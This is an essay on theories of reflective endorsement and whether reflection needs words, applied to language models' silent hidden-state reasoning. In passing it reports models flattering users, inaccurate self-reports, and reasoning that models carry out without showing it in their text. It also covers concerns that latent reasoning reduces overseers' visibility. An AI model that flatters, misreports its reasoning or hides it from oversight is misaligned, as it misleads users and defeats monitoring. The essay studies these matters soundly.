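# Whether reflection must be put into words: silent reasoning in neural networks and theories of reflective endorsement

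## What are reflective endorsement and reasoning without words?

Reflective endorsement is an agent's approval of one of its own desires or values after considering it. A smoker who craves a cigarette may, on reflection, wish the craving gone. The same person may want to finish a marathon and fully endorse that desire. Many philosophers hold that a desire that survives this scrutiny shows what the person values, and that the craving does not, however strong it is. They disagree about what the approval consists in. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, a paper on personal autonomy, lists some common answers: the agent has a further desire about the desire that moves it, takes that desire to be a reason for acting, or at least is not alienated from it. Harry Frankfurt, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Bratman each developed a well-known theory of this kind.

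The theories concern people, who can mostly say what they have been thinking. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out pages of deliberation, but they also do a great deal of computing that never becomes text. The theories had little reason to address whether any of that silent computing could count as reflection. The answer depends partly on what happens inside the models and partly on whether reflection requires words.

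### A model that flatters

Suppose a user shows a language model a plan to sell meal kits for $8 each, with ingredients that cost $11. The model is inclined to flatter, and it replies that the plan is bold and nearly ready for investors. It could give the same reply whether or not it endorses that inclination. It might have no attitude to the inclination at all. It might disapprove, as the smoker disapproves of the craving, and flatter anyway. Or it might approve after considering the matter, perhaps because encouragement keeps beginners going.

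Real models behave like this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 made it noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode records user reports that ChatGPT had praised a business idea for "shit on a stick". Later models still overpraise. In tests for *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning but in only 1.3% on economics questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 67.7% on moral reasoning. Business plans, like moral questions, have no answer key, so the rate of excessive praise for them is presumably closer to the rate for moral reasoning.

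*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a user's false claim. Calling the meal-kit plan bold is praise, while agreeing that $8 covers $11 would be sycophantic agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and their users' well-being, points to training on human preferences as the source of the inclination, because a model learns to affirm users when the ratings reward affirmation. This doesn't settle whether the model would endorse the inclination on reflection, since people also get many inclinations from their upbringing and, on reflection, keep some and disown others.

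### How a model computes, and what it writes

A language model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The stack has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer updates the vector, partly with information from the vectors of earlier tokens, which it gets through a mechanism called attention. For instance, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", the model has to use information from "keys" rather than from the nearer "cabinet". The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state.

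After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token.

This loop also lets the model carry a result from a late layer back to the first. Later positions can read earlier hidden states through attention, but only in higher layers, so a result that first appears at layer 60 cannot get back to layer 1 unless the model writes it down as tokens. Once the model has written "each kit loses $3", every layer of the next forward pass can work with that fact.

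A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, uses the loop. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to writing out the working of a hard math problem. The model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so it writes down an intermediate result and continues from there. The text is an incomplete record of the computation, and researchers disagree about how much of the reasoning it contains. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before the text reveals it.

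Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a model carries out in hidden states and does not write down. An ordinary model can do some of it within a forward pass, as it would if it registered that the kits lose money and still went straight to "bold". Some newer designs extend the silent stretch by feeding back a hidden state where an ordinary model would feed back a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form:

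$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $e_{t+1}$ is the input vector for the next step, and $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned conversion. After a set number of these steps, the model resumes producing text.

The two channels differ enormously in capacity. By the reckoning of *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), a token carries about 15 bits, which is enough to pick one item out of some 33,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for 40,960 bits, or about 2,700 times as much. (That is a figure for room. A model need not fill it with anything that deserves the name of thought.)

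Another way to extend silent computation is recurrent depth, which runs a vector through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its "thinking". Hashim reports that the technique was recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

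### Four things that "reflection needs words" can mean

Machine-learning researchers use "reflection" in a narrower sense than philosophers do. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a model reflects when it copes with mistakes in earlier reasoning. The reflection is explicit if the model writes tokens that identify the mistake, and implicit if it reaches the right answer without them. A model could be excellent at this and still have no view on its own habit of flattering. The philosophical sense is closer to the one in *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024), where people use reflection to decide what to do. In reflective endorsement, an agent applies that kind of thinking to its own motives.

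Somebody who insists that reflection in this fuller sense needs words could be making any of four demands.

The strictest demand is that the deliberation be outward, in writing or speech. The flattering model would meet it with a chain of thought such as "I am about to praise this plan because the user is hoping for praise, and that will cost them money." Much of the demand's appeal is that outsiders can easily check for such text. But it looks far too strong when applied to people, since it would mean that nobody ever reflects in silence. It is also easy to satisfy. Models learn from human writing, which includes many sentences about having searched one's conscience, so a model could produce one even if the praise was already settled and the sentence had no influence on it.

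A milder demand is that the deliberation run in inner words, as when a person talks to themselves silently. It is less obvious what this would be in a neural network, but there is now a candidate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified patterns in hidden states that each correspond to a word the model is disposed to say, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes a test in which Claude had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" appeared, followed at later layers by the pattern for "seven", but Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting.

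It is doubtful that this amounts to inner speech. The method yields a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how the words combine. If the patterns for "flattery" and "bad" appeared together in the meal-kit case, they might belong to the thought that flattery is bad, or to the thought that the plan is bad and therefore calls for flattery. Only the first would be a criticism of the inclination.

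The same experiments show that a model can continue a task while its hidden states contain word-linked patterns that its text contradicts. The researchers found out which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the opening of its reply to commit it to the other. The pattern for "BUT" became strong right after the commitment, much stronger than when the opening stated a plain factual error. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. Something like an objection was present in word-linked form in the hidden states but absent from the text. However, a "BUT" alone is much less than a considered verdict on a preference, and it may mark only a clash between the reply and what the model would normally have said.

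A third demand is that the agent be able to put the deliberation into words accurately if asked. This permits silence, and even processing that involves no inner words at the time. For example, a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text and uses the count to decide when to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the count normally stays outside the word-linked patterns but enters them when the task requires it. Similarly, an appraisal of flattery could steer the reply without words, yet be put into words when the user asks, "Did you mean that?"

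The important word is "accurately". If the user asks the flattering model why it praised the plan, it will certainly answer, but it may make the answer up. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. They point to similar failures in people, such as choice blindness, where experimenters secretly switch what a person chose and the person often explains a choice they never made. Robison-Green (2021), in *Human Identity, Animal Identity, and Reflective Endorsement*, treats failures of self-knowledge like these as a reason to give reflective endorsement less authority in humans too.

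The weakest demand is only that the agent represent the attitude under review as an attitude, and as its own, whether or not it does so in words. The flattering model would need an internal state that stands for its own inclination to flatter, as distinct from states that stand for the plan, the hopeful user or flattery in general. This demand is easy to confuse with the stronger ones because a sentence such as "I am inclined to flatter" is the most familiar way to represent an inclination. Whether an agent can represent its inclinations without such sentences is a substantive question about minds.

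A model might meet this last demand but fail the one about ability. Suppose a hidden state represents the model's own tendency to praise, and later layers use that state to tone the praise down, but when asked, the model outputs a stock line about balanced feedback. This is the converse of the empty chain of thought, because the attitude was under review but the model could not describe it accurately.

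### Consciousness, and which values to attribute

None of the four demands is a demand for consciousness. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences, from access consciousness, which is having information available for report, reasoning and the control of action. A simple script can print "I regret my flattery" without experiencing anything, and a person can presumably feel a toothache without putting it into words. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues call Anthropic's findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models so far uncovered by research on the models' internal mechanisms, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have any experiences. Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle about experience to disappear once science explains access in enough detail. Even on their view, information only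 has to be available for report, and nobody has to report it. Reflection might still need consciousness, but showing that would take a separate argument, because it would not follow from a need for words.

The choice among the demands changes which values one attributes to a model. Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic wants to know whether flattery is something a model values or a habit it would disown. If only outward deliberation counts, a model that silently registers its flattery as a fault has not disowned it, and a model that deliberates entirely in vectors has no reflectively endorsed values. If representing the attitude is enough, far more systems are candidates for having such values, and the hard part is to find the representation and show that it affects what the model does.

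Text has been a convenient basis for such attributions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on a wide range of theories "language agents", programs that use a language model to act on goals and plans stored as text, have beliefs and desires, with English as their language of thought. As more of the deliberation moves into hidden states, less of it can be read, but this might remove only the evidence of it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the Astra report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The concern was that people would no longer be able to see what a model was reasoning about, which makes sense only if the reasoning can go on without the text. A philosopher who thinks that words are part of reflection itself makes a much stronger claim. The flattering model's developers could have every reason to want a written record, but that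 would not support this claim.

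## Do theories of reflective endorsement ask for words?

The best-known theories of reflective endorsement discuss desires, reasons and plans but hardly mention language. The structure of most of them implies that an agent could meet their conditions without words. They require a higher-order attitude, which is an attitude about another of one's own attitudes, and some don't require the actual agent to have even that.

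The answer depends largely on what kind of thing endorsement is. Suppose that Maya, a smoker, endorses her wish to quit. Her endorsement could be an event that happened last night, when she lay awake, thought about her lungs and her daughter, and decided in favor of quitting. It could be a standing state that persists while she sleeps, as her belief that Paris is in France does. Or it could be a fact about what she would approve if she thought the matter through, even if she never does.

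Requiring words makes immediate sense only for the event. Thinking something through takes time and has steps, and sentences are an obvious candidate for what those steps consist of. A standing approval is like Maya's belief about Paris, which has no steps. She can express the belief in a sentence, but she can hold it without any sentence running through her head. A hypothetical verdict doesn't require anything to have happened at all. One could still insist that a standing approval be articulable, meaning that Maya could state it accurately on request, but that is a claim about an ability and needs its own argument.

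### Frankfurt: from volitions to satisfaction

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The physician wants to have the craving but does not want to act on it, so this second-order desire is not a second-order volition.

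Frankfurt's main examples are three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to prevail, which it never does. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire prevails. Frankfurt allows that wantons may reason and deliberate about how to get what they want, so a mind could write pages of intelligent planning without endorsing or rejecting its own motives. A language model that wrote a long chain of thought about how best to please the user with the meal-kit plan would be deliberating in this way.

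The second-order desire itself can be quite inconspicuous. A person can have a desire without knowing it, or while believing the opposite, and a footnote extends this to desires about desires. Frankfurt adds that people may form their volitions capriciously, and that some are moved by kindness, as they want to be, "without any explicit forethought". So he does not require outward or inner words. He can't require accurate report either, since someone with an unconscious second-order desire could sincerely deny having it. What remains is that the agent have a desire about a desire of its own. (Frankfurt does think that people need reason in order to become critically aware of their wills, so he probably expected some awareness in the usual case. He does not tie it to speech.)

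The theory soon ran into a regress. If a first-order desire is truly Maya's only because a second-order desire backs it, something must also make the second-order desire hers, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt had said in 1971 that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that stopping there is arbitrary. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's replies. He first compared the person who stops to someone who has done a sum and has no reason to expect a different result if they repeat it. Then, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he gave up the idea that the person has to do anything to end the regress.

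He replaced it with satisfaction, a state of the whole mind in which there is no tendency to change its condition. Maya identifies with her wish to quit if she has a higher-order desire in its favor and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction requires no further belief, feeling or intention, and in Frankfurt's words "it is not necessary for him to do anything at all". An extra act of approval would need approval in turn, but satisfaction stops the regress because it is an absence, which needs no approval and leaves nothing to put into words.

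But having no tendency to change cannot be enough for endorsement. A thermostat has no tendency to change its setting, and a language model whose parameters stay fixed during use may have no tendency to lose its inclination to flatter, yet neither is endorsing anything. Frankfurt recognized this and required that the lack of a tendency to change come from the person's appreciation of their own condition. This again requires some self-awareness, though not necessarily in words.

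Peeters objects that the combination is unstable, because self-awareness in Frankfurt's theory came from forming higher-order desires, which is an activity. David Velleman worries that people may stop resisting a desire because they are depressed. Both objections suggest that satisfaction is too passive to amount to taking a stand. Requiring people to put their satisfaction into words would not obviously help, since a depressed person can also sincerely say that things may as well stay as they are.

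### Korsgaard: stepping back from an impulse

*The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard, 1992) starts from the fact that people can notice their impulses and step back from them. Once Maya notices the craving, it no longer simply moves her, and she has to ask whether it gives her a reason to smoke. She answers by asking whether she could will a principle of acting on such impulses as a law. Her answer depends partly on how she sees herself, for example as a mother or a runner, and ultimately as a human being. Korsgaard applies this test to particular motives and not just to human nature in general, so she treats endorsement as much more like an event than Frankfurt does in his later work.

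Of the standard theories, Korsgaard's most seems to require words, because questions, answers and general principles all seem to need sentences. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self must decide anything when it could just watch, and why it must decide on the basis of general reasons. If Korsgaard is right that it must, silent reflection would have to involve more than a flash of approval. The agent would have to represent the impulse as an instance of a kind and judge whether impulses of that kind are reasons. Korsgaard's account of the test requires the agent to have distance from the impulse and to reach a verdict that can govern action, but it does not settle whether a mind can make such a judgment without language.

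Language does enter the theory elsewhere, when Korsgaard adapts Wittgenstein's argument against private language to argue that reasons, like meanings, must be shareable. If so, Maya's reason for quitting must be one that someone else could in principle understand. This comes close to requiring that reasons can be put into words, but it does not require anyone to put them into words.

### Bratman's policies

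Michael Bratman, whose papers on the subject appear in *Structures of Agency* (2007), agrees with Watson that a desire does not gain special authority just by being second-order, since it is still one desire among many. He attributes that authority to self-governing policies instead. A self-governing policy is a standing intention about how much weight, if any, to give a desire when deciding what to do. Maya might have a policy of treating her cravings as no reason to smoke, even when they are strong. The policy connects the decision she made in January with what she does at a party in March, and so helps to make her a single agent over time. Bratman thinks the policy gets its authority from this role, provided that it does not clash with her other self-governing policies.

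A policy is a state, even if it began with an event and a sentence ("No more cigarettes"). People can also come to have policies without announcing them to themselves. Maya does not need to recite hers at the party for it to guide what she does, and she might be bad at describing it.

The policy's content is still demanding, because it concerns the agent's own desires and how much weight they get in deliberation. If a model flattered less after OpenAI retrained it, that change alone would not amount to a policy against flattery. The model would also need a lasting state that represents its inclination to flatter and gives that inclination less weight when the model chooses a reply.

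### Ideal advisors

Other views don't require the agent to have actually endorsed anything. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his own body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. This advisor would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even if he has never heard of dehydration and would reject the advice. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly explains reasons for action by what agents would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Full rationality includes having the relevant true beliefs, having no relevant false ones and deliberating correctly.

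Railton and Smith were writing about people's good and their reasons, but one can easily adapt their views into a test on which people really value whatever they would approve of after ideal reflection. This test doesn't require the actual person to put anything into words, or even to have a higher-order attitude. Lonnie, for example, may never have considered any of his desires.

Words could still matter to the ideal reflection, because someone has to specify how the improved agent thinks. A language model might reach different verdicts on its flattery depending on whether it reasoned for longer in text or was given more silent computation. The test would then give no single answer until someone chose between the two procedures. But this is a problem about how to find out what the model would approve, and it does not show that the model must put anything into words to have values.

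### Taylor's case for a vocabulary

At least one prominent theory gives language a role. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Charles Taylor accepts Frankfurt's idea that people evaluate their desires but thinks they do so in two very different ways. Maya might skip a cigarette to save money. Or she might skip it because she sees the craving as degrading and giving in to it as weak. Taylor calls the second kind strong evaluation. It relies on contrasts such as higher and lower or brave and cowardly, and people need a vocabulary to draw these contrasts. He also thinks describing a motive helps shape it. If Maya comes to see her craving as illness rather than weakness, her shame may lift, and she is then no longer evaluating quite the same motive.

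This is a good reason to think that human reflection in its richest form depends on having a language, but each act of endorsement need not take place in words. Maya may have learned the vocabulary years ago and now see the cigarette as beneath her without putting this into words. Language models have learned human evaluative vocabulary from an enormous amount of text. If having the vocabulary is what matters, then on Taylor's view a model that deliberates in text has no advantage over one that learned from the same text but deliberates in vectors.

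### Deliberation can't go all the way down

Suppose that somebody insists on explicit deliberation anyway, perhaps because it seems to be what makes an action rational. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012) that it cannot play this role. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people act for a reason only if they have first deliberated about the action.
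2. Deliberating is itself something that people do. They can start it, put it off or do it badly.
3. They do it for reasons, for instance because a decision is important.
4. By the supposition, then, anyone who deliberates for a reason must first have deliberated about whether or how to deliberate.
5. This earlier deliberation was also something done for a reason, so it needed another before it, and so on without end.

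Nobody completes an endless series, yet people do act for reasons. The supposition must therefore be false, and some responses to reasons do not depend on deliberation. Premise 2 fits the ordinary practice of holding people responsible for how they think, which Atheist Ethicist (2018), a blog that summarizes the argument, stresses.

The requirement of deliberation could be weakened in two ways. The first is to count past deliberation as enough, as when a driver who once thought about every gear change now shifts without thinking. But the first deliberation in anyone's life had none before it. The second is to say that an action is done for a reason if the agent *would* have chosen it after deliberating. But that imagined deliberation must also respond to reasons, or its result is worthless, and on the same account it can do so only because of some further imagined deliberation. Arpaly and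 Schroeder conclude that there must be processes by which people respond to reasons without deliberating, and that such processes are everywhere. Arpaly (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, mentions intellectual conversation, where people mostly don't deliberate about what to say next. She denies that they once deliberated about such things and have just become fast at it.

Richard Holton, who reviewed the pair's book *In Praise of Desire*, finds the regress argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents can answer it in several ways. For instance, they could reject premise 3 and say that deliberation sometimes just starts, as a worry does. This would end the regress, but it would also make every rational action depend on a process that the agent did not undertake for any reason, which was supposed to be the problem with undeliberated action. The argument seems strong enough to refute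 the claim that explicit deliberation makes all responses to reasons possible, but perhaps not every more careful version of that claim.

Written reasoning in language models has a similar structure. A model does not write out reasons for each token of its chain of thought before producing it. If the chain is any good as reasoning, the unwritten computation must already be sensitive to what the earlier sentences mean and what follows from them. Some of the reasoning must therefore happen outside the text, though this sensitivity may fall far short of reflection.

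In *How to Engage Reason* (2004), Railton raised a closely related regress against Korsgaard. She had discussed a person conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever they want a drink. A belief and a desire cause the movement, but it is not rational, so she concluded that rational agents must also recognize the belief and desire as a reason. Railton pointed out that conditioning could produce this recognition too. Requiring the agent to recognize the recognition would only postpone the problem.

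Korsgaard was aware of the threat. In later work she answers that some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, are part of what it is to act. An agent follows them in seeing certain considerations as reasons, without needing the principle as an extra premise. This looks like a sensible place to stop, but it concedes that a principle can guide an agent who has no explicit thought about it. Railton himself concluded that "a certain blindness enables us to see". A defender of explicit reflection who allows such guidance for foundational principles needs some reason to forbid it for the rest.

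### Fluent agents and Huckleberry Finn

In *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency* (2009), Railton argues that a good driver or a witty talker responds quickly to many considerations, and that stopping to examine each one would usually make the performance worse. Deliberation relies on the same kind of competence, because a person has to notice which considerations are relevant and sense when to stop deliberating. On this view, reflection is another thing people do more or less fluently, and it could hardly be what makes them agents.

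Fluent agents usually stand behind what they do, but Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn does not. Huck is traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, decides to turn Jim in and sets off to do it, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being weak.

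Arpaly, most fully in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), treats Huck's case as inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment, and inverse akrasia is doing the right thing against a mistaken judgment. On her reading, Huck has come to respond to Jim as a fellow human being and deserves praise for acting on that response, even though he has never concluded that slavery is wrong. Holton notes that the praise is harder to defend if Huck was moved only by a desire never to hand over a friend, since that desire would also lead him to shield a friend who was about to do something dreadful.

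In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) use inverse akrasia to argue against theories that identify the real self with reflective reason or higher-order volitions. They propose that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action fit into the whole personality, meaning how deep they are and how little they conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Huck's sympathy might fit well in this sense even though his explicit verdict goes against it.

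Huck's case is weaker evidence about silent reflection than it may seem, because on Arpaly's reading he disapproves of his sympathy and so does not silently endorse it. The case does show that a clearly worded verdict can be a poor guide to what is best in a person, since Huck's deliberation is articulate but wrong and his wordless response is better. Arpaly's own point is that endorsement matters less than many philosophers have supposed.

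Frankfurt could describe Huck differently. He says that second-order volitions need not be moral judgments, so Huck could want to act on his loyalty to Jim while believing it is wicked. Later in the novel, Huck tears up a letter that would have given Jim away and decides to go to hell for it. By then he does seem to endorse his loyalty, though he would still say it is wrong.

### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

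In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith objects to the way philosophers appeal to reflection to solve problems about knowledge and agency. They hope it will help because unexamined beliefs can be mistaken and unexamined desires can seem merely to happen to people. But reflection produces more beliefs and desires, which have causes of their own. If an unexamined desire is not fully Maya's, then an unexamined desire about that desire is not fully hers either, and examining the second desire produces a third that she has not examined.

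Like Robison-Green, Kornblith appeals to failures of self-knowledge. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. A shopper who had talked the choice through in her head would have met a requirement to reflect in words, but she would probably have become more confident that her pair had the better knit.

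This weakens the idea that reflection has authority because it is accurate. It is less of a problem for Frankfurt's and Bratman's theories, because Maya can be wrong about why she craves cigarettes and still be against the craving.

### Where the agent stands

That last point suggests the best reply on behalf of reflection. Defenders of reflection can accept that people respond to reasons without deliberating, and that these responses can be rational and even admirable. Whether a person endorses those responses is a further question. For example, two parents might both give in whenever their child cries at bedtime, and be equally quick to notice real distress. One is content to be like this, while the other regards the habit as softness and wishes it would stop. A complete account of how they respond to the child could still leave out this difference, which is what theories of reflective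 endorsement are about.

Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, distinguishes the capacity to deliberate and act on the result from the capacity to identify reasons and respond to them *as* reasons. Philosophers often conflate the two. Arpaly and Schroeder deny that acting for reasons requires either deliberation or the ability to regard something as a reason. They may well be right about acting, but a theorist of endorsement can agree and still reply that endorsing a motive takes more than acting on it.

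So the reply works, but it requires only that the discontented parent have some attitude that counts against their softness as a trait of their own, not that they put that attitude into words. Suppose they never have. They wince when they give in, arrange for someone else to do bedtime, and are pleased with themselves on the rare evening when they hold out. The wince alone might be a reaction to the noise, but the whole pattern makes most sense as disapproval of their own softness. It would be strange to hold that they had no view of it until they first thought "I'm too soft". Putting the attitude into words might sharpen it, as Taylor would expect, and would certainly make it easier for others to discover.

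The idea of answerability provides a better argument for some connection with words. In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), Andrea Westlund considers people who defer entirely to someone else and may be perfectly satisfied with doing so at every level of Frankfurt's hierarchy. She argues that they lack a readiness to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. A wince cannot answer an objection, so if taking a stand includes being ready to defend it or give it up under criticism, the theory requires that the agent be able to say what the stand is.

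Westlund's condition adds to the theories of Frankfurt and Bratman, and it is plausible for self-government among people who owe each other explanations. It concerns what agents could do when challenged. They need not have deliberated in words beforehand, and they may learn what moved them only from the challenge. A model would come close to meeting the condition if it could give its true reason for praising the meal-kit plan, and if it praised less once the user had shown what was wrong with that reason, even if it had written nothing before the praise.

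## Can a mind think about its own attitudes without language?

A theory of endorsement might not mention language in its definition and still depend on it. Frankfurt's early theory requires a desire about a desire, and perhaps no creature without a language could have one. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued for this in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He credits animals and infants with real thoughts and with choosing actions for their consequences, but holds that they cannot think about thoughts and so lack, for example, higher-order desires. On this view, a dog that wants to chase a squirrel cannot also want to be free of that desire.

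### Bermúdez's argument

Bermúdez's term for thinking about thoughts is intentional ascent. He claims that it requires semantic ascent, which is thinking about words. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's View on Inner Speech*, set out the most detailed version of his argument, which he published in 2018. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. When people reflect on a thought, they consciously make that thought the object of another thought.
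2. So something they are conscious of must represent the first thought.
3. Anything that does this is either image-like or language-like.
4. It must also show the thought's structure, meaning what its parts are and how they fit together.
5. Images don't show a thought's structure.
6. Sentences do.
7. The sentences could belong to a natural language, such as English, or to the "language of thought", an innate mental code in which, on one influential theory, the brain does its thinking.
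8. Nobody is conscious of sentences in the language of thought.
9. So people can reflect on a thought only when a natural-language sentence represents it.

Much of the argument depends on premise 4. Suppose Maya catches herself reasoning that if she is stressed she needs a cigarette, that she is stressed, and that she therefore needs one. To criticize this reasoning, she has to find its weak part, which is the "if" claim. A mental picture of herself smoking at a messy desk has no part that corresponds to "if". Bermúdez's example is the thought that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant. The sentence separates the church, the restaurant and the relation between them, whereas a picture of the street presents them all at once. Anyone who has the thought must be able to recombine its parts with other things.

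The sentence need not be silent, since Bermúdez allows that Maya could say it aloud or write it in a diary. His claim therefore amounts to a demand that reflection run in words, whether outward or inner. It has an important limit, though. In a set of replies to critics, Bermúdez (2026) says that he is talking only about conscious thinking about thoughts, and that there might or might not be an unconscious kind. Frankfurt's second-order desires can be unconscious, so the argument doesn't reach all of them. (It also leaves open whether a hidden state in a neural network could play the role of the sentence, since it is unclear what conscious access would be in a network.)

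### Objections and replies

The argument works by elimination, so it depends on considering every candidate. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words*, points out that Bermúdez admits to having little idea what carries the thoughts of creatures without language. Bermúdez can hardly have ruled out, then, that whatever carries them could also make a thought available for reflection. Butterfill also complains that even if people can think about a thought only through a sentence they could use to communicate, elimination doesn't explain why.

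Philosophers distinguish a thought, such as the thought that smoking is calming, from its vehicle, which is whatever in the head carries it. Robert Lurz (*In Defense of Wordless Thoughts About Thoughts*, 2007) argues that Bermúdez seems to confuse the two, or else to confuse a thought's vehicle with the representation that somebody uses to hold the thought in mind. As a rough analogy, people can think about the news without thinking about newsprint, and they can refer to a story as "this morning's lead story" even though that phrase shares none of the story's structure. Maya might likewise pick out a thought as "that thought again" without spelling it out.

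Lurz also objects to settling the matter by argument alone, because researchers have been testing experimentally whether animals can think about the attitudes of others. Bermúdez generally responds to such experiments by saying that animals have more primitive analogues of this ability. An ape that takes food only when a rival isn't looking may represent what the rival can see, which is a relation between the rival and the food, without representing what the rival believes. This reading is reasonable for some experiments but risky as a general policy, since one could redescribe almost any success by an animal this way. Bermúdez himself says that the matter needs more work.

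Bernués and Jorba raise a different problem, which is that inner speech is usually fragmentary. A person hurrying out of the house may think "supermarket!" and not "I need to get to the supermarket before it closes". If unconscious processing already settles which thought the fragment expresses, it is hard to see why reflecting on that thought should take a full sentence, or any words at all. If the conscious words must themselves show the thought's structure, even ordinary full sentences may not do so. Philosophers since Frege have held that grammar often disguises logical form, so Maya would need to reflect in something like formal logic, which hardly anyone does.

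Bermúdez accepts that unconscious processing makes inner speech unambiguous, but he denies that this processing can replace reflection. It explains why people rarely wonder what their inner speech means. They still need the sentence to have a conscious object to evaluate. He also thinks ordinary language displays enough structure. For example, medieval logicians explained in plain Latin the difference between every farmer beating some donkey or other and there being one donkey that every farmer beats.

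Bermúdez doubts that fragments have much of a role in reflection, and he thinks that thinking about thoughts is much less common than people suppose. This makes his view more defensible but less relevant to endorsement. By reflection he means checking whether one thought supports another, which plausibly requires having the thoughts' structure in view. Disapproving of a craving seems to require less. Maya has to single out the craving and be against it, but she doesn't have to analyze its structure. Bernués and Jorba make a similar point about attributing thoughts to other people, which Bermúdez also counts as intentional ascent. A mother who finds pillows arranged under her daughter's blanket can grasp what the girl hoped she would believe without first putting that belief into a sentence.

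### Clark: words as a tool

Andy Clark defended a weaker claim in *Magic Words* (1998), where he compares language to sextants, maps and slide rules. Such tools let people do things they would otherwise do badly or not at all, and language helps them inspect their own thoughts. In his later book *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark writes that a thought put into words "becomes an object for both ourselves and for others". Maya can return to the sentence "I only smoke when I'm with Dan" tomorrow, when Dan is elsewhere and the craving has passed, and ask whether it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023), Clark thinks sentences are useful in this way because they stay stable when the context changes and aren't tied to any one sense, such as sight.

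An experiment with chimpanzees gives some idea of how symbols might help. Clark (2005), in *Word, Niche and Super-Niche*, describes work in which chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic shape with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and another shape with pairs of different objects, such as a cup and a shoe. They could then judge whether two *pairs* were alike in this respect. Two cups and two shoes match, for example, because each pair contains identical objects. Chimpanzees without the training couldn't do it. The suggested explanation is that the trained animals recall the shape for each pair and simply compare the shapes, which turns a hard question about relations between relations into an easy one about shapes. If so, some of the benefit comes from having any stable symbol, and a few bits of plastic fall far short of a public language. (The chimpanzees were thinking about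 cups and shoes, however, and not about their own thoughts.)

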